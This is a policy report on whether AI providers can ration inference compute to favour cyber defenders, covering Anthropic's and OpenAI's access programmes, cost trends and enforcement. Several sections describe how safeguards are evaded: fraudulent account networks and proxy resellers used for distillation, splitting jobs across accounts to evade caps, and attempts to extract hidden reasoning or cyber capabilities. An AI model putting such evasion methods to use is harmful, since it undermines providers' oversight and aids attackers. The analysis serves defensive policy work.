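- Specialized Access is for authorised testing of systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and allows up to 25 users. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

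Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that the company adjusts its safeguards from tier to tier. It also imposes security conditions, which for Red Team Access include background checks, organisation-controlled devices and strong log-in protection. In the developer console, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses the programme's access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. But user limits indicate little about how much compute an organisation can use, because 25 people can direct far more than 25 agents.

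Anthropic measured how much the tiers matter by testing one model, Claude Opus 5.5, with the safeguards of each. The test had ten challenges, each requiring the model to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages, and the model tried each challenge five times. Help Net Security gives the results:

| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the programme | 50 of 50 | 0 |
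| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

Outside the programme, the safeguards stopped every attempt at the first prompt, so a larger inference budget would not have helped. Some of the 16 attempts that failed under Red Team Access might have succeeded with more tokens, but the published results don't compare budgets. An honest security tester in late 2026 therefore needs permission before the size of the budget matters.

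Anthropic also gives defenders some of the benefit of Mythos without letting them prompt the model. Since August, it has let companies on its Enterprise plan have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws and suggested patches. The scans count as ordinary token use, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), so a company that wants more of its code scanned pays more. Anthropic set up a separate $35 million fund of credits for open-source projects, which often have no budget for scans.

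### One model under two names

Fable and Mythos are the clearest case of a developer restricting who can use certain capabilities without rationing compute. Anthropic sells Fable to the public and Mythos to vetted organisations. The 5.1 versions are one model with different safeguards, and both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Their successors both cost $8 and $40 and have the same fast-mode price. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes them as "the same underlying model". The earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also shared the same specifications, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, including limits of 1 million tokens on the text the model can take in at once and 128,000 tokens on each output.

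Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 respond differently only when the safeguards flag a Fable user's request. Most Anthropic applications then send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, both weaker models. On other subjects, Fable and Mythos perform almost identically. On a test of scientific research tasks carried out by agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

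A vetted hospital security team and an unvetted software company therefore pay the same for a week-long run. Safety researchers also pay the same as capability researchers, who work to make AI more capable. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for machine learning research in which the model repeatedly changes something, measures the result and tries to improve it. Much capability research works this way, and the cybersecurity and biology safeguards do not cover it. So this arrangement gives safety researchers no advantage over capability researchers, even if it helps cyber defenders.

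### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and later expanded it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). Like Anthropic's programme, it has tiers, and OpenAI grants access according to how far it trusts and has checked the user. In April, OpenAI added $10 million in credits through a grant programme (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*). Members may test only systems that they own or have explicit authorisation to test, and may not share or sell their access.

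OpenAI runs a second programme, Daybreak. Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's main models to support common defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised cyber models for more sensitive work. By September, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak.

On 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to the programme, ten times the credits that Anthropic had promised for Glasswing, and aimed to have defenders use it within six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to defenders with small budgets:

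- water, wastewater and electricity operators
- state and local governments
- community and regional banks
- nonprofits and open-source maintainers

The $1 billion is hard to convert into an amount of compute, partly because OpenAI describes it in one place as subsidised access and in another as also covering training, technical support and partnerships. It is also credit for OpenAI's own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, so what it costs OpenAI depends on how far the company's prices exceed the cost of running the models. Defenders have to apply, and applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model, according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

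A week later, OpenAI announced that it would approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue at half the standard commercial price. This is rationing by price, since a government team with a fixed budget can buy twice as many tokens. On the capability curve of AISI's hypothetical model, one doubling adds about five percentage points on each task. The team could instead check twice as many systems, which may do more good if nobody has checked the additional ones before. The discount does not apply to Daybreak Red, which is for the most sensitive work.

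| Programme | Who gets in | What they get | Subsidised compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to October 2026 | About 200 organisations with critical software | A model withheld from the public | Up to $100 million in credits |
| Cyber Verification Program, in its October 2026 form | Vetted organisations, and individuals in the lowest tier | Mythos models and fewer blocks | A separate $35 million fund for open-source security |
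| Trusted Access for Cyber, from February 2026 | Verified individuals and teams | Tiered access to cyber capabilities | $10 million in credits |
| Daybreak, as of September 2026 | Verified defenders | Main models (Blue) or specialised cyber models (Red) | Part or all of $1 billion, and half price on Blue for government bodies |

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that these arrangements have made AI companies a new centre of power, because they now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. Through the credits, the companies also help decide who gets compute. For example, a water utility that can't pay for long runs needs a company to approve both its access and its credits.

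### When capacity runs short

A company without enough chips to serve everyone has to choose who gets access. Anthropic faced this choice when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It included the model in its paid plans for two weeks and planned to remove it on 23 June, after which subscribers would pay per use. It intended to restore Fable 5 to the plans once it had enough capacity, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026).

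The US government disrupted that plan when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. On 26 June it approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. When Fable 5 came back, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly limits on it until 7 July, and would then have to buy credits, according to an announcement that Montti quoted in Search Engine Journal. Anthropic later extended that offer to 19 July. It now includes Fable models in its more expensive plans and charges users of cheaper plans by the token for them.

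Anthropic linked only its original plan to capacity, so the later terms may have had other commercial reasons. Whatever the reason, Anthropic divided subscribers by what they paid, so a Pro subscriber who volunteered to maintain widely used open-source software was treated like any other Pro subscriber.

A dispute in April came closer to allocating scarce compute by purpose. Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of about 120, and the White House objected. Officials were mainly concerned about security, but some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without making the model less useful to the government. The Wall Street Journal reported this in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, and attributed the worry about compute to one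 unnamed person.

An administration official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House objected to the expansion, but *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) relied on the Journal's report for the worry about compute. There is good evidence that the White House opposed the expansion, but much weaker evidence that a shortage of compute was one of the reasons.

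If the unnamed source was right, officials wanted to keep other defenders out partly to protect the government's own use. Rationing of this kind favours whoever has the most influence over the provider, which may not be the group that would prevent the most harm. The objection did not last long. After several weeks of work with the government and other partners, Anthropic announced the June expansion, which was about twice the size of the disputed one.

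### What developers use themselves

AI developers don't need to buy tokens or apply for access to their own models, and they can use them before anyone else. In the weeks before it announced Glasswing, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It has continued to use its own compute for defence, and between April and October its scans of open-source software found 5,500 vulnerabilities.

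Other internal projects show how much compute a developer can put into a single job. For the release of Fable 5.2, Anthropic had the model coordinate more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a working prototype of an operating system. In another demonstration, 1,000 agents spent 30 hours converting an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes both projects.

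The operating system took at least 192,000 agent-hours if all the agents worked throughout. If each wrote an average of 10 tokens per second, which is only a guess, they would have written 6.9 billion tokens in total, and a customer would pay about $276,000 for the output alone. Anthropic pays what it costs to run the chips, which is presumably less. It advertises that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand agents, so a customer can try something similar, but at the list price.

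These were demonstrations for a product launch, so they are weak evidence of how Anthropic divides its internal compute between safety research, capability research and everything else. Rationing customers' compute would not change that division, which may matter more to safety researchers than any customer programme.

### Does anyone ration compute in favour of defenders?

None of these programmes reserves large inference budgets for defenders or safety researchers while capping everyone else on the same model. Glasswing gave its members large budgets, but the public couldn't use the model at all. Daybreak's credits and discounts put no limit on other customers.

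A footnote in Anthropic's price list may be one small exception. It reads "No 5-hour limit for verified accounts", which suggests that some users can avoid a usage limit by passing a check. If the check only confirms identity, a verified attacker would benefit as much as a verified defender.

Safety researchers get even less from these programmes than defenders do. OpenAI gave a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate its cyber capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic named safety testers among the groups it wanted to add to Glasswing. Both companies offered access to a model for testing, but neither stated a budget for long research runs.

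Private contracts might include arrangements that neither company has announced, such as guaranteed capacity for a government agency. Judging by its published terms, though, Anthropic already has most of what a rationing scheme would need. It checks users' identities and purposes, assigns them to tiers, and counts their tokens. To implement the proposal, it would also have to cap each Fable customer's total usage, stop selling credits beyond the cap, and exempt the vetted users of Mythos.

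## Can a provider enforce limits on inference compute?

A provider can easily cap how much compute one account uses, because it already counts every token for billing. It has much more trouble telling whether 1,000 accounts belong to 1,000 customers or to one. A cap would therefore restrict honest companies and attackers with few resources, while a well-funded group could evade it by collecting false identities. Anthropic's disputes with companies that copy its models give some idea of how many identities such a group can collect.

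### Where a limit can apply

A call is one request to a model and the model's answer. According to the documentation Ansari examined as of May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the cloud services of Google and Amazon all count the tokens in each call and can separate hidden reasoning and cached text from the rest. A provider could set a limit on each call or at any of several higher levels.

| Level | What the provider can observe | How a user could exceed the limit |
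|---|---|---|
| One call | Tokens of every kind | Make more calls |
| One task | A series of calls, which may or may not belong together | Start another task |
| One account | Total use, payment method, network address | Open another account |
| One organisation | Combined use of its projects, and sometimes identity documents | Register another organisation or use another provider |
| One cloud customer | Tokens, if the customer buys a hosted model; mainly chips and hours, if it rents hardware | Use another cloud |

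Tasks are the hardest to measure because the customer's own software can run the agent loop. The provider then receives a stream of calls with nothing to mark where one task ends and the next begins. A provider that hosts the agent can measure the whole run, and Anthropic sets separate limits for agents it hosts. Anthropic and Google attach a cryptographic signature to the model's hidden reasoning, which lets them check that the reasoning is genuine when the customer's software sends it back with the next call. These signatures might help a provider link the calls in a run, but a user could avoid this by starting again with ordinary notes instead of the signed reasoning.

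Existing account limits mostly control the rate of use. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens per minute, and its highest allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens. A customer who used the lowest tier's full allowance all day would send 43 million input tokens, close to the largest budget in AISI's cyber study. Rationing would also need a limit on total use over a week or month.

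Customers also reach higher tiers by paying. OpenAI had five paid tiers, and an account qualified for the top one after $1,000 in payments. So the companies have software that can treat users differently, but they have set it up to reward spending.

When a developer sells its model through several clouds, a customer could use Claude, for example, through Anthropic, Amazon and Google at once. None of the three companies would know the customer's total use unless they shared their records. Google keeps the prompts and answers for some Anthropic models, including Fable and Mythos, for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's own retention rules.

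### Why price excludes so few attackers

The most expensive run in AISI's cyber study cost less than $60. If a provider multiplied its prices by 100 to keep attackers out, that run would cost almost $6,000. A criminal gang that expects a large ransom could still pay that, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software could not.

Raising prices would drive out most defenders and safety researchers long before it stopped a state. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Noam Brown estimates that a dedicated state could easily spend $10 million on inference. That would buy about 167,000 runs at $60 each, or about 1,667 at $6,000 each.

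To restrict attackers without restricting defenders, a provider needs a limit that customers can't lift just by paying more. It has to set a cap for each person or organisation and raise it only after checking who they are and what they do, so the cap's effectiveness depends on how reliable that check is.

### How dividing the work weakens a cap

Suppose each account may use *C* tokens a month. Someone who wants to run a job of *T* tokens within a month then needs *T*/*C* accounts. If the provider halves the cap, that person needs twice as many accounts and has to pay to obtain and replace them. This adds little expense if false identities are cheap.

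Users can divide some jobs into smaller ones with almost no loss in results. For example, a search for easy flaws in 1,000 unrelated programs can be run as 1,000 separate searches. On many tasks, several short runs can do better than one long run even when there is only one problem to solve.

A job that needs one continuous attempt is less efficient to divide, because each new session has to take in what the previous ones learned. If a session has a budget of *B* tokens and needs *h* tokens to pick up the work, the share left for new work is 1 − *h*/*B*. To illustrate with invented figures, if *B* is 10 million and *h* is 200,000, the user loses 2% of the budget. If *B* is 400,000, the user loses half. Each handover can also lose details that the notes leave out. Brown adds that parallel methods finish sooner than one long chain of reasoning but use compute less efficiently, so someone forced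 to work in parallel may need more compute in total.

Splitting a task across accounts therefore adds the most overhead when the cap is small compared with the information each session needs. A cap that small would also stop a great deal of ordinary programming. With a cap of several million tokens, handovers are only a minor obstacle, and the provider has to rely on recognising that the accounts are connected.

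Using several providers makes that recognition even harder, because each provider sees only its own part of the work. But the user may then have to do some of the work with a weaker model.

### Evidence from distillation campaigns

Unauthorised distillation of Claude has been a long and public test of Anthropic's account-level controls. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

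Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The companies bought it through proxy services, which resell access from large networks of accounts on Anthropic's platform and on other companies' clouds. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it.

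The fraudulent accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each. A single agent run in the power-electronics study made 153 requests, so if an exchange is one request, the average account made as many requests as four or five such runs. Few caps that allow normal programming would stop that. Usage varied widely, however. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, so a cap on account totals would have constrained it more.

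Later campaigns were larger. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of using more than 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 26 per account per day. ThePrint reports a later count from Anthropic of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. These peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account.

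A limit of 100 exchanges per account per day would have forced the operators to use about 30,000 accounts at the peak, and they had apparently used almost that many in the spring. The same limit would have interrupted one ordinary run in the power-electronics study. A token cap would not have had exactly this effect, because exchanges vary in length. Still, the comparison suggests that a cap strict enough to hamper such an operation would hamper many honest users first.

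Anthropic has since reported much better results. In October, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new methods had cut distillers' data harvest by around 90 to 99%. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the proxy networks by then controlled hundreds of thousands of accounts, opened with false identities and stolen means of payment. It says Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours, imposed tighter usage limits on persistent offenders and, from 24 September, charged for some of the requests it blocked.

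Most of this success depended on recognising attempts to extract transcripts of Claude's hidden reasoning. The amount of reasoning extracted fell by a factor of 10 to 100 after Anthropic introduced a classifier to flag these attempts. A provider enforcing a compute cap would have no forbidden content to look for, so it would have to connect accounts by other signs, such as the shared payment methods and synchronised timing that exposed DeepSeek's accounts in February.

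Two of the new controls would help enforce a cap directly. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic now restricts how reasoning data moves between accounts and stops new accounts from editing Claude's earlier context. Both should make it harder to begin a long run on one account and continue it on another, but they don't prevent it, because a user could still carry over ordinary text.

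CNN Chile reports that Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to extract cybersecurity capabilities from Claude Fable 5 and found that the safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says that Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and to a model from another laboratory. A compute cap at one company could likewise push attackers to competitors, so it would work better if they adopted similar caps.

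All these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping distillation and in showing that its safeguards work. Anthropic also says it expects to keep updating its defences as people find ways around them, and that it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to evade the new ones.

### How a provider would set a cap

To set a cap, a provider would first choose a specific harm to prevent, such as a complete attack on a company's network. It would measure how often the model succeeds at several inference budgets, find the budget at which the success rate becomes unacceptable, and set the cap below it. It would also have to account for repeated attempts. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts with 8 million tokens each, a monthly cap of 80 million tokens allows ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 18%.

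The unit used to set the cap also matters. A cap on raw tokens counts conversation history in full each time it is resent, although cached text costs customers very little. A cap on spending at list prices avoids this problem, but it loosens whenever the provider cuts its prices. After a 20% price cut, customers can buy 25% more tokens under the same spending limit.

The largest difficulty is that nobody has measured most of the curve relating performance to inference spending. Brown calls current safety evaluations "broken" because testers usually run them on budgets of less than $100, while a state could spend $10 million, which is 100,000 times as much, or nearly 17 doublings. AISI's hypothetical model gained 5.4 percentage points per doubling, and at that rate 17 doublings would take a model from almost certain failure to almost certain success. Real curves may flatten long before that,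 but testers can't find out where on a $100 budget.

Brown wants developers to project performance at budgets they have not tested, but he points out that if a model can work for months, the only way to be sure what it will do after a month is to run it for a month. Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting especially promising for inference gains, because performance tends to follow regular scaling laws, but they think it is still hard to base safety decisions on forecasts. They also describe a more practical standard that developers increasingly use, in which testers ask what someone with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than seeking its absolute limit. A cap would help define those resources for ordinary customers, but would help very little for a state that can buy thousands of accounts.

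Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, proposes that developers declare their budgets and test at several levels. There are three reforms:

- Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call. Auditors would check it against signed technical specifications and logs.
- Developers would test dangerous capabilities at several budgets, up to the largest available in deployment.
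- For high-risk uses, developers would log the model's full reasoning and show it to auditors on request.

Regulators could add these measures to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and national safety institutes could add them to their test procedures. Caparelli Piochi argues that none of them needs a research breakthrough. Logging would still have limited value, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

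These reforms would provide information for setting a cap but would not impose one. The declaration is also too narrow for agents. *The Inference Gap* notes that one agentic task can involve hundreds of calls, so a developer could truthfully declare a modest budget per call while customers used hundreds of times as much on a task. To support rationing, the declaration would have to cover the most an account or organisation can use in a month.

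### Which controls are ready

Ansari rates 20 ways to govern inference by how ready they are for use. Fifteen are "currently deployable", which means only that at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. The mechanisms below matter most for a compute cap.

| Mechanism | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens, including hidden reasoning | Deployable now | All four companies do it |
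| Limits on requests and tokens | Deployable now | All four companies publish and enforce them |
| Account identity and request records | Deployable now | All four have them, in varying depth |
| Secure hardware that confirms which model ran | Two to three years away | The hardware exists, but model providers do not offer it with their services |
| Mathematical proof that a computation took place as stated | Five to ten years away | Proofs for the largest models take far too much compute |
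| Measuring the energy used by each request | Speculative | No provider offers it |

A second rater independently assessed seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreeing with Ansari on five and differing by one point on the other two. The ratings are reasonable judgements about technology, but they are weak evidence of whether a control works against someone determined to evade it.

In a separate assessment, Ansari finds 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against users with few resources, six against users with moderate resources and three against state-level users. None is adequate against a state that operates the model itself, because it can run the model outside the provider's platform. Rate limits are adequate only against users with few resources, but they are one of three mechanisms that Ansari considers partly effective even against a state that operates the model itself. Ansari argues that the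 state would still have to go through a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale. However, a state that only wants to break into a few networks would have little need for that scale.

Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, are more cautious about some of the same controls. They consider whether a control would catch misuse in practice, while Ansari's readiness ratings measure only whether the technology exists. For example, a cloud company could monitor inference compute for unusual spikes, which might reveal someone searching code for vulnerabilities, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that such searches use enough compute to stand out from normal activity, or that they will continue to do so.

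They see more promise in combining signals. If a classifier flags dangerous content while compute use jumps, the company could inspect the relevant records, unless the activity fits a verified customer's legitimate purpose. They also suggest that AI companies add another internal review before putting a model into service with extended reasoning. A scheme that already identified vetted users would help with combining signals, because the company would know which spikes to expect.

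Ansari also warns that any control that identifies powerful AI work by how much compute it uses will weaken as algorithms become more efficient.

### Cloud companies and chips

A limit set by an AI company does not affect people who run a model on rented hardware. Cloud companies could identify these customers, and several researchers have proposed "know your customer" rules like those that banks follow. These rules suit training better than inference, because a company that trains a large model rents many chips for a long time, while inference customers may send a huge number of small requests, often from automated software.

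Goemans and colleagues note that critics consider customer checks at cloud companies incompatible with other rules, such as privacy rules. Monitoring what customers do is even harder. For a hosted model, an automated system could keep only the records that strongly suggest a particular kind of misuse. For customers who run their own models on rented chips, the cloud company might need advances in confidential computing, which lets software process data while keeping it hidden from the machine's owner. Even then, Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring at the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

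Governments can also restrict the chips themselves. US export controls limit sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Ord argues that the growth of inference weakens export controls, customer checks and the monitoring of data centres. Training a large model works best with all the chips in one place, but inference can run in many smaller data centres. More companies can therefore supply it, and governments have more places to watch. Some networks divide a single request among machines in several countries.

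The total supply of chips still matters despite dispersal. Brown thinks governments and companies undervalue inference capacity as a strategic advantage, because a model's weights matter less when its performance depends on how much compute it can use. A country with few chips would struggle to run a million agents, but it could concentrate its chips on a handful of important targets. Export controls are therefore better suited to slowing a national programme of automated research than to preventing one long cyberattack.

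Export controls also leave remote access open. The Chinese companies in Anthropic's February disclosure used Claude without owning the chips it ran on. Anthropic, which supports export controls, replies that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so the controls still limit what a company can do with Claude's answers. But someone who only wants the answers doesn't need those chips, so the provider has to rely on its own account checks to restrict them.

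Limits built into chips might eventually cover rented and privately owned hardware. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), discusses a proposal called FlexHEG, in which the hardware would record its computation and could prove that certain operations had not occurred. The design is at an early stage. Most of the hardware controls in the paper target training, and as of April 2026 researchers had not produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute.

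### What a cap adds to identity checks and refusals

A compute cap adds very little when the provider can recognise and block the requests, as in Anthropic's test of its access tiers. It matters more when the work looks innocent, when someone splits a harmful job into harmless-looking requests, or when an attacker gets past the refusals.

A rate limit also makes bans more effective. If a new account can use *r* tokens an hour and the provider bans it after *t* hours, the attacker gets at most *r* × *t* tokens from it. With a ban after two hours, Anthropic's lowest-tier limit of 30,000 input tokens a minute would allow 3.6 million input tokens, and its highest-tier limit would allow up to 1.2 billion. A provider could give its investigators time to act by keeping new accounts on a low limit and raising it as it learns more about the customer. This is probably the best use of a rate limit against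 people with many false identities, but it depends on quick detection, and Anthropic's two-hour bans followed activity that its systems could already detect.

A cap can also limit the damage when an identity check fails. A thief who takes over the account of a vetted hospital security team gets the team's model and its relaxed safeguards. A cap matched to the team's normal work would at least stop the thief from running thousands of agents on that account.

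Favouring researchers also gives others a reason to pose as researchers. Anthropic reported in February that distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened verification for all three. Larger inference budgets would make the security research programme even more attractive to distillers. The provider would need stricter checks for the groups it most wants to help, and genuine independent researchers would find those checks hardest to pass.

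Counting tokens is less intrusive than reading prompts, which Ansari compares to surveillance of communications. But to stop people from splitting their work among several accounts, a provider has to compare payment details, network addresses and patterns of use across accounts, which is more intrusive than counting tokens alone.

A cap also catches many more legitimate users than a good classifier does. Anthropic's classifier for distillation has a false-positive rate of less than 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. A cap that restricts only the heaviest 1% of customers would presumably restrict almost entirely honest ones. The two rates are not directly comparable, since the first counts requests and the second counts customers, but high token use is a poor sign of danger.

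Customers who reached the cap would include software companies with large programs to maintain, mathematicians and biologists with long computations, and universities that share one account among many people. Businesses that build products on a model would be especially likely to reach it. A tutoring company with 50,000 students may look to the provider like one very heavy user. To treat the company fairly, the provider would have to raise its cap and trust it to limit each student, or require it to pass on enough information to measure each student's use separately. If the provider trusts the company and the company doesn't check its students, an attacker can get more compute by signing up as one.

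## How long does an advantage in compute last as costs fall?

Suppose a provider lets vetted defenders use 20 times as many tokens on each task as everyone else. If the cap on everyone else works, falling costs would probably erase the defenders' advantage in one to two years. Outsiders who switch to an open-weight model might catch up in four to seven months. Both figures are rough. Researchers disagree widely about how fast AI is getting cheaper, partly because they measure different things.

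### Token prices, token counts and the cost of a task

The average cost of one success is the price of a token, multiplied by the tokens used per attempt, divided by the success rate. A task can therefore become cheaper because tokens cost less, or because a newer model needs fewer of them or fails less often.

The price per token can rise while the number of tokens needed for a task falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath when set to reason at length. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million tokens to get the same score at a low reasoning setting. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. These figures imply that each token cost nearly three times as much.

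The token prices of the strongest models have not fallen steadily. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, halving about every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. Flagship prices showed almost no steady trend, because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) explains that developers usually release a new model at about the same price as the models it surpasses. Buyers get more capability for their money, but the old model's price barely moves.

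What matters for rationing is the cost of a fixed capability, meaning the cost of completing a given task at a given success rate with the cheapest suitable model. It falls mainly when someone releases a cheaper model that can do the same task.

### Estimates of the yearly fall

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how fast token prices were falling on six benchmarks. It took the scores of record-setting models as thresholds, found the cheapest model that reached each threshold at each date, and fitted an exponential trend to the prices. For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small model, beat its score on GPQA Diamond for $0.12, about 310 times less. Across all thresholds, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The median rose to 200-fold when Epoch used only data from January 2024 onwards.

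These figures are prices per token. Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which gain most from extra inference, because they write so many more tokens that comparing prices per token would be misleading. In February 2026, Epoch AI called the estimate poor evidence on this question and said it was probably unusually likely to be distorted by models that had trained on the benchmarks or on similar questions. Ruiloba Portilla gives a larger fall of 73-fold.

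Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of completing a whole benchmark instead. They multiplied the tokens each model had used by the prices at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, then fitted this equation:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where gains are harder. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the cost of reaching a given score changes.

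The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on competition mathematics and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold annual fall. The software estimate is very uncertain. It uses only 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a slight rise in cost to a 32-fold fall. This uncertainty matters for rationing because software repair is the closest of the three benchmarks to the work of attackers and defenders.

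The cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond also fell faster at higher levels of performance, by 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models and 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring. New capabilities may therefore become cheap especially quickly, although developers may also have tuned their cheaper models to well-known tests.

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. This newer estimate accounts for token use as well as price. According to Zhu, Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance since 2023, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. An attacker trying to keep costs down would search in much the same way.

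Zhu's own estimate is far lower, with the price per token at constant capability falling about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single scale of capability and compared it with 21,024 list prices. Other reasonable ways of handling measurement error and suspect benchmarks gave falls of 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold. The estimate covers prices across the whole market, including models that a careful buyer would avoid, while the other studies follow the cheapest suitable model. It is useful for economic statistics but probably understates how quickly an attacker's costs fall.

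Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, and the direction of the trend changed with the method and the period:

- from April 2025, a rise of about 36% a year
- from September 2025, a rise of about 120% a year
- from March 2026, a fall of about 38% a year

All three results are statistically compatible with no change. In the November version of the paper, Zhu withdrew an earlier result for completed tasks because the data did not establish it. Zhu took the token counts from one set of measurements in the summer of 2026 and had to apply them to earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of the cheapest options. These results therefore neither support nor refute Epoch's 13-fold estimate.

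The best-supported estimates are that the cost of completing a task falls 5- to 13-fold a year. The estimates of 50-fold and 73-fold are less well supported, but they suggest how quickly an advantage could disappear.

### Do high inference costs persist?

The best available performance has been getting more expensive even as any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the highest-scoring model on their benchmarks became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. They give an example of how both trends can hold. If the price of inference falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the better score costs 10 times what the old one did. Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes the same two trends in the cost of testing models.

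Ord emphasises the rising costs. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he complained that people extrapolate the length of tasks agents can complete without asking what those tasks cost. He also claims that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training software rewards success, helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Users then pay for the longer outputs every time they run the model.

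Ord also used two graphs that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If he is right, developers can't easily replace expensive inference with better training.

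Epoch AI agrees that new capabilities can be expensive at first but disputes that they stay expensive. Ord's cost data covered models that were the best available at release, so they did not show how much cheaper the same work became later. Epoch estimates that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first completes it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch also distrusts the 10,000-fold figure because it depends on slopes read from a few points on graphs without numbers on the horizontal axis. Newer training methods may give better returns.

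Redwood Research questions whether costs at the frontier are rising relative to the cost of human labour, which is the comparison that matters to an employer. It compared what agents spent on tasks with what people would charge for the same work. At the task length where each new model succeeded half the time, the ratio of agent cost to human cost had not increased from one model to the next, although longer tasks cost more in total.

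On balance, Epoch's argument matters more for rationing. High prices may always keep the newest capability out of attackers' reach, but defenders worry about particular attacks, and those get cheaper over time. Ord's argument matters for vetted users because, if the best performance keeps getting more expensive, their budgets will have to grow for them to stay at the frontier.

### Converting a budget into a head start

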